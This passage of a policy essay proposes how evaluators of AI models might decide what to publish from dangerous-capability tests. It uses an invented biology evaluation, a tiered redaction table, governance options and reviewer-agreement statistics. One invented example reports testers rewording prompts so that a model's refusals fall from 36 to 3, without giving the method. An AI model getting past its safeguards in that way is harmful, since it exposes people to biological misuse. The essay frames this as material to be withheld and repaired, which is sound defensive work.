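Saying which systems are unaffected can also help an attacker work out what was withheld. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Along with the companies' assurance about the newer standards, this leaves an attacker with fewer algorithms to investigate. It also prevents unnecessary alarm among banks, so the benefit may well outweigh the risk. But each further denial shortens the list of remaining algorithms, a danger METR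 warns about in its staff rules.

The methods are clearly withheld for safety, since criminals or hostile governments could use them. Commercial interest probably favors disclosure here, because a dramatic discovery advertises what a company's models can do. In the November assessment, commercial and safety reasons both favored secrecy, which made them hard to separate.

The secrecy could end once most organizations have replaced the affected algorithms with newer standards. The methods will then be much less dangerous, and other researchers will be able to check them. Anthropic and OpenAI can't use their own switch as the end date because many other organizations will take longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, even a complete switch won't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

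## A worked guide for a biology evaluation

The published advice doesn't give evaluators a table in which to look up a particular fact. The guide below shows what such a table might look like. The evaluation, scores and quoted passages are invented, and the guide names no real agent, technique or test question.

An independent evaluator has tested a new AI model shortly before its release. The test has 120 private questions about practical problems in laboratory biology, 24 in each of five subfields. The model answered 85 of them correctly, or 71 percent. The evaluator also tested 24 biologists with doctorates, who averaged 54 percent. Before the test, the evaluator had decided that the developer would need stronger safeguards if the model beat the experts by at least ten percentage points. The model beat them by 17. The developer plans to offer the model only through its own online service,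 so it can repair a faulty safeguard for every user at once.

The evaluator writes the guide before running the test, when nobody knows which results will be embarrassing. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organization, recommends similar timing for biosecurity projects in general. Researchers assess information hazards when they propose a project, again early in the work, and at the end. The first form takes less than half an hour and the second about an hour. The final assessment is meant to catch hazards that nobody expected. Researchers also rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, which an evaluator could use to decide how much protection each fact needs.

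### The guide

The guide uses three reporting tiers, much like the Forum's. The first is public. The second is open to trusted reviewers, outside experts who are identified by name and have signed confidentiality agreements. The third is restricted to the developer and the relevant government bodies. When a restriction expires, the information becomes public unless the evaluator writes down a reason to extend it.

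| | Topic | Tier | Harm from wider release | Expires | Wording for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fact and date of the test | Public | None expected | – | "We tested the model for biological risks in May, before its release." |
| 2 | Number and type of questions | Public | None expected | – | "The test had 120 private questions on practical problems in biology, with short written answers." |
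| 3 | Overall scores of the model and the experts | Public | May draw attention to the model | – | "The model answered 71 percent of the questions correctly. Experts averaged 54 percent." |
| 4 | Score in any subfield | Trusted reviewers | Shows an attacker which of the model's answers to trust | When the developer retires the model, or after two years | "We measured the score in each of five subfields. Trusted reviewers have the figures." |
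| 5 | Sample question: the text of any real question or answer | Developer and government | Could teach part of a dangerous task, and would spoil the test | When the evaluator has retired the test and standard textbooks contain the answer | "We wrote this sample question for publication. It is as hard as a typical test question, but its subject is harmless." |
| 6 | Threat model: the steps of an attack and where the model might help | Trusted reviewers | Could serve as a plan | After five years | "We wanted to know whether the model could give expert advice on laboratory problems to someone with little training." |
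| 7 | Elicitation method: prompts, tools and extra training | Trusted reviewers | Would help people get dangerous answers | After two years | "Four researchers spent six weeks trying to get the model's best performance. They gave it software tools." |
| 8 | Safeguard failure: whether the evaluator found one, and how it works | Developer and government | Would help people get past the safeguards | When the developer has repaired it, or after 12 months | "We send our findings on safeguards to the developer and the government first, whether or not we find a weakness." |
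| 9 | Participants' number, qualifications and working conditions, without names | Public | None expected; names could expose them to threats or bribes | – | "Each of 24 biologists answered 30 questions. They could use the internet but not AI." |
| 10 | Conclusion against the threshold | Public | Suggests to an attacker that the model is worth trying | – | "The model crossed our threshold, which was to beat the experts by ten percentage points." |
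| 11 | Reviewer disagreement | Public | None, if the wording leaves out protected details | – | "One of our three reviewers thought the test was too narrow to support this conclusion." |
| 12 | Limitations | Public | Slight; may hint at dangers the test missed | – | "Answering written questions is easier than doing the work in a laboratory." |

Unlike the radar guide, this one has public wording for every topic. Much of that wording gives details that McCaslin and colleagues expect in a good model report. For example, readers can't judge the experts' score of 54 percent without knowing who the experts were, how many questions each one answered and what help they could use.

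Reviewer disagreement is public because hiding it would keep readers from knowing how firm the conclusion is, as happened with the Nth Country Experiment. Evaluators can usually describe a dispute without describing the danger. In a sample passage by McCaslin and colleagues, three of eight team members disagree with a risk rating. The passage gives each person's argument and explains how the company resolved the dispute, but contains nothing that would help an attacker.

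Real test questions need a restriction that the three tiers don't cover. Only the government may see them until the evaluator retires the test, because a developer might train its next model on them. Unlike a restriction in a defense guide, this one has no date by which it must end, because the answers could still be dangerous in twenty years.

### Three hard choices

**Scores by subfield** would help readers more than any other restricted fact, because a model that did well only in harmless subfields would be much less worrying than a model that did well in the most dangerous subfield. But, like the grades in the nuclear tests, a high score in one subfield would show an attacker which of the model's answers to trust.

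If the evaluator withheld only the most worrying score, readers could calculate it from the published ones. Suppose the public report gives the scores for four subfields, which add up to 62 correct answers out of 96. Readers already know that the model answered 85 questions correctly in total, so they can subtract 62 and learn that it got 23 of the 24 questions right in the missing subfield. Withholding two subfield scores would still reveal their combined score. The Department of Defense would treat this as classification by compilation, like the border figures in the radar guide. The evaluator's guide therefore restricts the score in any subfield.

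The public loses less than it might seem, because a score based on 24 questions is imprecise. A model that gets 23 right might answer anywhere from 80 to 99 percent of similar questions correctly. Readers most need to know whether the conclusion depends on one subfield, and the evaluator can tell them that without giving the scores.

For the sample question, both McCaslin and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would accept a real question with the dangerous details blacked out. However, someone could now ask a capable AI model to suggest what belongs in the gaps. The evaluator would also have to retire the question.

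Published laboratory methods have helped would-be attackers before. Atanda and colleagues write that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started a biological weapons program in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group copied methods from scientific journals and set up a rudimentary laboratory, though it never carried out the planned attack. This case is a good reason to protect questions and answers that describe procedures, but it is little evidence about whether publishing a score is dangerous.

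The evaluator therefore writes a substitute question. It can choose a safe subject using *BioTIER* (2026), which describes a benchmark for testing whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. The benchmark divides biology into three sets. A model should refuse all questions in the high-risk set, answer those in the middle set only for verified researchers, and answer those in the "related biology" set for anyone. The related set includes harmless subjects and general or commonly known facts about risky ones.

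For the sample question, the evaluator writes a difficult practical problem about a harmless subject. A question about a commonly known fact on a risky subject would be too easy. A few of the experts try the sample to check that it is about as hard as the real questions. Readers can then see how hard the test is, but not how closely the real questions relate to a dangerous task. A government scientist who has read the real questions could publish an attestation on that point.

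**The elicitation method.** Elicitation can change the result considerably. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, extra software and computing time raise a model's average score from 47 to 64 percent, a difference large enough that it could decide whether the model crosses a threshold. A model may also do badly because it has been instructed to refuse dangerous questions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that outside evaluators who can see those instructions may be able to tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

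The guide restricts the exact prompts, tools and training data because they could help someone misuse the model. It lets the evaluator publish how many people worked on elicitation, for how long, and what general kinds of help they gave the model. Trusted reviewers can read the restricted details and attest to whether the effort was serious.

This compromise works better when a model crosses the threshold than when it falls short. The model in this example crossed it, and more skillful elicitation would only have raised its score. If it had scored 50 percent, readers would have had good reason to wonder whether the evaluator tried hard enough. A description such as "six weeks" would not have reassured them much, so the conclusion would have depended heavily on the attestation.

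### Applying the guide to a report

The evaluator's full report has 60 paragraphs. A reviewer compares each one with the guide and finds that 41 can be public, 13 are for trusted reviewers and 6 are for the developer and government. If the reviewer simply deleted everything restricted, the public version would have 19 gaps. By using the guide's public wording, or a sentence that reveals no more than that wording, the reviewer can replace 12 of the 19 paragraphs and delete only 7:

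| Topic | Tier | Paragraphs withheld | Replaced | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by subfield | Trusted reviewers | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Threat model | Trusted reviewers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Elicitation method | Trusted reviewers | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Real questions and answers | Developer and government | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguard failure | Developer and government | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **19** | **12** | **7** |

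The reviewer deletes a paragraph when a replacement would be empty or repetitive. For example, the reviewer deletes one of the paragraphs on elicitation, a list of prompts, because the public version already explains in general terms how the evaluator worked with the model.

The guide didn't clearly cover one paragraph, which described how the model had pointed out a mistake in the evaluator's answer key while answering a question. The reviewer asked the evaluator, who decided that the mistake was a limitation of the test and therefore public, as long as the report didn't identify the question. The guide's next edition can mention errors in the answer key.

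Here are two of the restricted paragraphs, before and after the review:

| | Full report | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 23, trusted reviewers | "In subfield C, the model answered 23 of 24 questions correctly, while the experts averaged 54 percent. In the other four subfields together, it answered 62 of 96. A user could rely on its answers in subfield C without checking them." | "We measured the score in each of five subfields. Trusted reviewers have the figures. Leaving out any one subfield would not change our conclusion. [Rewritten for public safety]" |
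| Paragraph 47, developer and government | "The model refused 36 of the 40 most dangerous questions. After we changed the wording as described in Appendix D, it refused 3. The change takes ten minutes and requires no technical skill." | "We tested whether people could get around the model's safeguards. We send our findings only to the developer and the government until the developer repairs any weakness, or for 12 months at most. We use this wording whether or not we find a weakness. [Rewritten for public safety]" |

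The new version of paragraph 23 includes a claim that the full version doesn't make, so a second reviewer has to check it. Outside subfield C, the model answered 62 of 96 questions correctly, or 65 percent. The experts did about equally well in every subfield, so the model would still have beaten them by just over ten points without subfield C. The claim is true, but the reviewer also has to check what readers could infer from it. If the model had answered all 24 questions in a subfield correctly, leaving that subfield out would have brought the margin below ten points. Readers can therefore work out that the model didn't get a perfect score in any subfield, which is of little use to an attacker.

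Paragraph 47 is harder to make both safe and informative. A customer deciding whether to use the model would want to know that its safeguards fail in ten minutes. But publishing even that fact would encourage people to look for the method, and they might find it quickly. The Frontier Model Forum would likewise tell only trusted networks that a model has an exploitable weakness, even if the evaluator named neither the model nor the method. The developer in this example hasn't released the model yet, so the government can press for a repair before the public is exposed. After the repair, the evaluator can publish the failure and confirm that the method no longer works.

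Two visible deletions in the section on safeguards would suggest that the evaluator had found a failure, even with neutral wording around them. The evaluator therefore lists all seven deletions at the end of the report, each marked "[Paragraph removed for public safety]", so readers know how much is missing but not where it was. A note at the front explains that the public version rewrites 12 paragraphs and omits 7, and that none of the changes affects the conclusion.

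A similar arrangement has worked for a real study. Microsoft researchers found that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that got past screening at companies that make DNA to order. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers worked confidentially with those companies and others for ten months to improve the screening, and delayed publication until the improvements were widely used. They also consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, some of whom wanted full openness while others wanted restraint.

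The researchers published a paper in *Science* in October 2025 and sorted the sensitive data and software into tiers by how dangerous each part was. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, controls access to them. Scientists who want the restricted material must give their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to keep the system running. The rules allow the nonprofit to release material when the risk subsides, and to hand the job to another organization if it can't continue.

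*Science* rejected the first version of the study because it withheld too much detail for other scientists to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An evaluator who gave trusted reviewers only summaries would have the same problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of access to a company's private information, and notes that greater access makes claims easier to verify but increases security risks. In this example, reviewers should get all 13 paragraphs rather than a summary, which would add little to what the public already has.

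### What withholding reveals

The guide restricts the subfield scores whatever they turn out to be, even though a weak model's scores can hardly help an attacker. If the evaluator published reassuring scores and restricted worrying ones, readers who knew about this practice could infer from a restriction that the scores were worrying.

Suppose the evaluator doesn't publish its conclusion. Before seeing the report, a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model crossed the threshold. The reader also knows that this evaluator withholds the details 90 percent of the time when a model has crossed it, and 10 percent of the time when a model hasn't, for example to protect a trade secret. The reader opens the report and finds the details missing.

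Imagine 100 such evaluations. In 20 of them the model crossed the threshold, and the evaluator withheld the details in 18. In the other 80 it didn't, and the evaluator withheld the details in 8. So the details are missing from 26 reports, and in 18 of those the model crossed the threshold:

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

When the details are missing, the reader's estimate of the chance that the model crossed the threshold rises from 20 percent to 69 percent. Withholding them therefore reveals much of the result the evaluator was trying to hide. If the evaluator always withholds the details, they are missing from all 100 reports. The model crossed the threshold in 20 of those, so the reader's estimate stays at 20 percent.

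An evaluator could also try a compromise, and withhold the details of half the harmless results as camouflage. The next table compares the three rules:

| Rule | Withheld if the model crossed the threshold | Withheld if it did not | Reader's estimate when details are missing | Reports with details, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the result | 90% | 10% | 69% | 74 |
| Camouflage | 90% | 50% | 31% | 42 |
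| Uniform | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0 |

British public bodies have long experience with uniform rules. Under freedom of information law, they can sometimes refuse to say whether they hold a document. The Information Commissioner's Office explains in *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information* that they may refuse even when they don't hold it. If they refused only when they did, a refusal would reveal that the document exists, as in METR's example of the four companies. The commissioner accepted a refusal by London's city government to say whether it had information about an official car for the mayor, partly because attackers could use the answer and partly because a consistent policy was necessary.

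The regulator advises public bodies to publish a policy in advance that explains when they will refuse to confirm or deny. An evaluator should do the same, because a rule that readers learn about only after a bad result looks like an excuse. The evaluator also has to apply the rule to every model. A developer with a harmless result would want to publish its subfield scores as reassurance. If the evaluator allowed that, readers would become suspicious of any developer whose scores were missing, and the rule would soon stop working.

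**The effects of uniform secrecy.** When the evaluator's decision depends on the result, 74 of 100 reports contain the details, and in 72 of those the model didn't cross the threshold. A uniform rule removes the details from all 74. The public loses 72 sets of probably harmless details, and the evaluator withholds two dangerous sets it would otherwise have published. Outside scientists have less to check, so mistakes in harmless evaluations are more likely to go unnoticed. If the evaluator also kept its conclusion secret, readers would know no more about the danger than they did before the test.

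Publishing the conclusion as a separate topic avoids the worst of this. In all 100 cases, readers learn whether the model crossed the threshold, so they don't have to guess from what is missing. In the worked example, they also get the overall scores, information about the experts, the reviewer's objection and the limitations. They can't see the subfield scores or the exact elicitation method, but trusted reviewers can check those.

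The evaluator can separate the conclusion from the details because a broad statement usually reveals less than a narrow one. The ICO gives the example of a financial regulator. Confirming that it has received complaints about banks in the past six months is unlikely to do harm, but confirming a complaint about a particular branch in the past month might. Similarly, an attacker who reads "the model crossed the threshold" learns that the model may be useful, but not for what.

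Once the conclusion is public, the evaluator may be able to relax the uniform rule. Database designers have a similar problem when a system refuses some questions to protect people's privacy. UT Austin's *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, warns that refusals can reveal sensitive data and describes a solution called simulatable auditing. The system bases each refusal only on the questions and the answers it has already given, never on the hidden data. Anyone with the same information could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing new.

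An evaluator could apply this idea by splitting the line on subfield scores in two. The scores would be public if the published conclusion was that the model had not crossed the threshold, and restricted to trusted reviewers if it had. Readers could predict from the conclusion which rule applied. In the example of 100 evaluations, this would restore the details in 80 reports. It would also satisfy the experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum who wanted companies to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

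A model can stay below the threshold overall and still be very good in one subfield. The evaluator would then have to either publish a score that might help an attacker or make an exception that readers would notice. To address this, the guide could also require the model to stay below a fixed score in every subfield, and make the result of that check public. The uniform rule is safer until the evaluator has tested enough models to know how often such cases occur.

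## Who would approve, check and revise the guide

The evaluator in the worked example wrote its own guide, applied it to its own report and decided what to do with the one unclear paragraph. Readers have little reason to trust that arrangement. The Army's radar guide is easier to trust because the official who signs it has legal authority, the people who apply it must be trained, and a citizen who is refused a document can appeal. AI evaluators would need a substitute for each of these safeguards.

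Under the Department of Defense manual, the official who approves a guide must either be responsible for the information or be the organization's senior official for classification. That official must also have authority to classify at the highest level the guide uses. Nobody has that kind of authority over a private evaluator's notes, but a contract could partly substitute for it. If the developer and the evaluator attach the guide to their agreement before testing starts, neither can change it alone after seeing a bad result. However, the contract binds only those two parties, and the developer can refuse to sign it.

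Training is easier to replace. Defense officials with authority to classify must certify every year that they have taken a course, and those who miss it normally lose the authority until they take it. An evaluator needs only a few reviewers. It could test them on 20 invented paragraphs with agreed answers, much like the Energy Department's tests, and let them start work once they get nearly all of them right. It is harder to find people who know enough biology to recognize a dangerous detail but had no part in the evaluation.

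AI evaluation has no ready equivalent of the government's appeals panel, which can overrule an agency that refused to release a document. Someone who questions a cut in a model report can only write to the company. Evaluators could set up their own panel, but it would have only the powers that developers agreed to give it.

### Four possible owners

A guide needs an owner to approve it, settle unclear cases and revise it. There are four obvious candidates:

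| Owner | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and its safeguards best | Would decide how much bad news to publish about its own product | Its own staff, and evaluators who accept its terms |
| Outside evaluator | Knows the test best, but may know little about the model | Needs the developer's cooperation and sometimes its money | Its own reports, as far as its contracts allow |
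| Industry body | Can consult experts from several companies | Depends on members who may all want to hide the same kinds of facts | Members who agree to be bound |
| Government institute | Can use secret intelligence about threats and compare companies | May want to keep companies' goodwill or promote national industry | Little without a law, potentially a great deal with one |

Only **the developer** can judge some questions, such as whether a detail about a safeguard would help someone get past it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's AI law, acknowledges that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. It favors letting them design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims.

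A company can reduce its conflict of interest by putting the guide under an executive who is not responsible for research or products. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, describes this separation for the executive who monitors risk management. That executive could own the guide, but would still work for a company with a stake in the results.

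**The outside evaluator** wrote the questions and knows which answers are dangerous, but it may have had very little time with the model. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, two outside testers had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another.

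Under the EU Code, an evaluator that depends on the developer financially isn't independent, so a small firm might not qualify if the developer is its one large customer. Evaluators also keep control over publishing their findings under the Code, but within existing confidentiality obligations, so a contract that gave the developer a veto could still keep a finding from the public.

**An industry body** such as the Frontier Model Forum could write one guide for many companies. Rivalry among its members helps a little because no company gains from a rule that lets only its competitors hide bad results, but they might all gain from a rule that lets everyone hide them. The Forum's advice isn't binding, and three members' reports left out the sample question it had recommended.

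**A government institute** can employ people with security clearances, who may know which pathogens a terrorist group has tried to obtain. It can also notice when two companies treat similar results differently. But many government testers depend on companies' goodwill for access to models.

People also move between these organizations. After their work on the Carnegie report, one of its writers joined the California office that receives companies' safety reports, another joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper in a field with few experts, but an appeals panel would probably draw on the same small group, so it should publish its members' past and present employers.

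No candidate combines expertise, independence and power, so it makes sense to divide the job. The Defense Department has a format for this, called a core guide. When a program involves several organizations, an official senior enough to have jurisdiction over all of them signs a guide to the information they share, and each organization can add its own annex.

For AI evaluations, an industry body and several evaluators could draft the core guide, and a government institute could approve it. Each evaluator would write the annex for its own test. Developers could comment on everything but would decide only on their business secrets. If no institute would approve the guide, outside scientists could do so, and the evaluators could publish their names. That would give readers some assurance, but it wouldn't oblige developers to follow the guide.

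### What the law requires

None of the laws discussed here requires a classification guide, but two American states now regulate redactions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists the permitted grounds for redacting these documents and requires developers to explain each redaction.

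New York has adopted nearly the same rules. Legislators replaced much of the original law with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law.

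The EU Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since August 2, 2026. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
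|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary |
| Grounds for removing text | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; US national security; compliance with other laws | Same as California | Keeping safety and security measures effective; protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation for readers | The character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | Same as California | None required |
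| The full text | The developer keeps the unredacted information for five years | Same as California | The EU's AI Office receives the full model report, except for anything national security law requires the company to redact |

In California and New York, a developer may redact only what is necessary for one of the listed purposes, which don't include avoiding embarrassment. Neither law specifies how detailed the explanation for a redaction must be, so a label such as "trade secret" might be enough, even if it tells readers almost nothing. With a guide, the developer could cite the line that justified the redaction, and readers could look up the harm the redaction was meant to prevent.

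The redaction rules also have a large gap, because developers only have to publish summaries. Suppose a full report describes how testers got past a model's safeguards in ten minutes. The developer would have to explain blacking out that passage in its public report, but if it instead writes a summary that never mentions the passage, it has arguably redacted nothing. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may cover the worst omissions, but they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith.

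It is also unclear who would discover an unjustified redaction. The redaction clauses require the developer to keep the redacted text but don't require anyone else to read it. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists the removal of this requirement among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. New York's original bill would have given the attorney general access to a company's safety protocol with very few redactions, but the final version doesn't include this.

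The EU Code is stronger in this respect, because the AI Office can compare the full report with the public one. But it does less for readers, since companies have to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and don't have to mark or explain what they remove. A good rule would combine the two approaches by giving the regulator the full report and the public an explanation of what was removed.

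The state laws could still give a guide some legal force. Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A developer that put the guide in its framework would probably have to follow it too. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Because of this risk, a cautious company lawyer might advise keeping the guide out of the framework.

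These redaction rules apply to documents that developers must publish, so they do not cover an independent evaluator's report like the one in the worked example.

### Objections to a written guide

A guide could soon be out of date because developers release new models every few months. American officials may go five years between reviews of a guide and take up to a year to add an interim decision to it, so AI evaluators would need to move faster. The EU Code generally has companies update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and the guide's owner could review the guide on the same schedule. An interim restriction could lapse after three months unless the owner added it to the guide. Expiry dates would allow older information to be released once it was no longer dangerous.

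This works for secrets that have become harmless, but not for facts that become dangerous after they are published. Suppose evaluators have routinely named in their reports the general types of software they gave to models, and a new model then makes one of those types much easier to misuse. The owner can restrict that information in future reports, but can't recall the old ones. An interim memorandum also can't help until somebody notices the threat.

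A published guide might also show attackers where to look, which is why the Defense Department doesn't release even its unclassified guides. An evaluator could publish the open topics and the more obvious restricted ones, and put the rest in a restricted annex. All 12 lines of the biology guide could probably be public, since an attacker will already assume that evaluators test safeguards. The annex would name the five subfields, the agents and techniques that reviewers must remove, and any combination of harmless facts that would reveal a protected fact.

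Readers can't check the annex, so an owner could use it to hide an embarrassing topic. The owner can publish the number of lines in the annex and let an auditor read them, but then readers have to trust the auditor. A leaked annex would also be more useful to an attacker than most of the reports it was meant to protect.

Critics might also expect companies to use the guide to protect trade secrets. The guide can make this harder by listing dangerous information and business secrets in separate tables and requiring each cut to cite its table. For a business secret, the developer would describe the harm to the company and give an end date. The guide's owner could borrow the Defense Department's list of forbidden reasons for withholding information, but allow protection from competitors as a reason in the business table. Both tables would forbid withholding information to avoid embarrassment,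 and neither could restrict the conclusion about how the model compares with the safety threshold.

But some facts belong in both tables, such as the details of a faster training method. A company would prefer the safety label, because readers are less likely to object. The guide could require the company to declare both reasons, and a reviewer who had seen the full text could report whether the danger alone would justify the cut. The reviewer could judge whether the stated harm was plausible, but not whether it was the company's real motive.

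Finally, the guide needs a recorded exception procedure for cases its rules didn't foresee, such as the model finding a mistake in the answer key in the worked example. The reviewer holds back the paragraph, writes down what harm it might do, and sends it to the owner, who has ten working days to decide. The decision lapses after three months unless it is added to the guide as a new line. If the owner's deadline falls after the planned publication date, the report comes out without the paragraph, because it is easier to add a paragraph later than to take one back.

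If the guide's owner makes many exceptions, redaction is again being decided case by case, and the guide only adds paperwork. The owner should rewrite the guide if exceptions account for more than, say, a tenth of the withheld paragraphs. Readers would need the number of exceptions to notice the problem, but they might infer from a count for each report that a particular test had found something alarming. A yearly total for all reports would reveal less, though readers might have to wait months for it.

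### Challenge, audit and revision

The owner also needs a way to find out when the guide is wrong. A workable procedure might look like this:

1. Anyone can challenge a cut or a line of the guide. Employees and trusted reviewers who have seen the full text can do so confidentially.
2. Somebody who didn't make the original decision replies in writing within 30 days.
3. A challenger who disagrees with the reply can appeal to a panel of three people who don't work for the developer or the evaluator. They read the full text and decide within 60 days.
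4. If the panel overturns a decision, the owner changes the guide, so that later reports treat the same fact in the same way.
5. Once a year, an outside auditor checks a random sample of paragraphs from the full reports.
6. Every six months, the owner reviews each line and publishes a dated list of changes to the public part of the guide.

Ordinary readers can't say much about a paragraph they haven't seen, so the most useful challenges will probably come from insiders, who need protection. The EU Code lists not retaliating against staff who report serious risks to the authorities as one sign of a healthy company, and an agreement about the guide could extend that protection to insiders who bring challenges. The agreement would also have to make the panel's decisions binding, or a developer could ignore them.

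The auditor should choose the paragraphs, because a company could otherwise select the ones it had handled well. Under the EU Code, companies similarly give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. The auditor's sample should include paragraphs that reviewers made public, since some may contain dangerous details. The auditor should also compare the full report with the evaluator's raw results to find anything the authors left out before the review began.

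Companies will worry about letting another outsider see their secrets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes precautions from other industries, including supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file the auditor opens.

California is beginning to create a supply of auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 sets up government-approved verification organizations that developers can choose to use, and the approval criteria are due by May 1, 2027. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register with the state and meet independence standards. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, however, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

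Minor revisions to the guide need less scrutiny than substantive ones. The Defense Department lets staff correct spelling and punctuation without the responsible official's signature, but requires it for changes to what a guide protects, at what level, for how long or from whom. An evaluator could use the same rule. The guide's owner should also record the date of a review that changed nothing, so that users can tell whether an unchanged line is still current or has been overlooked.

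### Measuring whether reviewers agree

A guide should lead two careful people to make the same cuts. The evaluator can test this by having two reviewers independently apply the guide to the same report, and can publish how often they agree. AI researchers already use similar checks when people grade a model's answers. The EU Code mentions reporting the agreement between graders as one way to show that an evaluation is sound.

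Suppose a second reviewer works through the 60 paragraphs of the biology report. The rows show the first reviewer's decisions and the columns show the second reviewer's:

| | Public | Trusted reviewers | Developer and government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | 39 | 2 | 0 | 41 |
| **Trusted reviewers** | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| **Developer and government** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | 43 | 12 | 5 | 60 |

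They chose the same tier for 39 + 9 + 5 = 53 paragraphs, or 88 percent. That sounds better than it is, because most of the report is harmless. If both reviewers had kept their totals but assigned the tiers at random, they would still have agreed on about 54 percent of the paragraphs. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

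(0.883 − 0.541) / (1 − 0.541) ≈ 0.75

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The evaluator should also publish a simpler figure, the share of withheld paragraphs that both reviewers withheld. Of the 21 paragraphs that at least one reviewer withheld, both withheld 15, or 71 percent. For the other six, whether the public could read the paragraph depended on which reviewer got the report.

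The owner can use the disagreements to see what to fix in the guide. If four of the seven involved the elicitation method, the guide's line on that method probably needs clearer wording. The reviewers then settle their differences, with the owner's help if necessary. The evaluator publishes only the agreed version, so that readers can't combine the two reviewers' versions.

With only 60 paragraphs from one report, an observed agreement rate of 88 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 78 to 94 percent, so the evaluator should combine the results of several reports before drawing conclusions.

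High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that the guide is right, because a guide that restricted everything would produce perfect agreement. The evaluator should therefore publish the share of paragraphs withheld next to the agreement figures, and the auditor and the appeals panel should decide whether the rules make sense. Reviewers who have worked together for years may also agree because they share habits that aren't in the guide, so one of the two reviewers should come from another organization.

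The same method could test whether the guide is worth having. Two more reviewers with similar training would redact the same report without it. The guide would be making decisions more consistent if these two agreed much less often than the reviewers who used it. If they agreed just as often, the evaluator would need some other reason to keep the guide.
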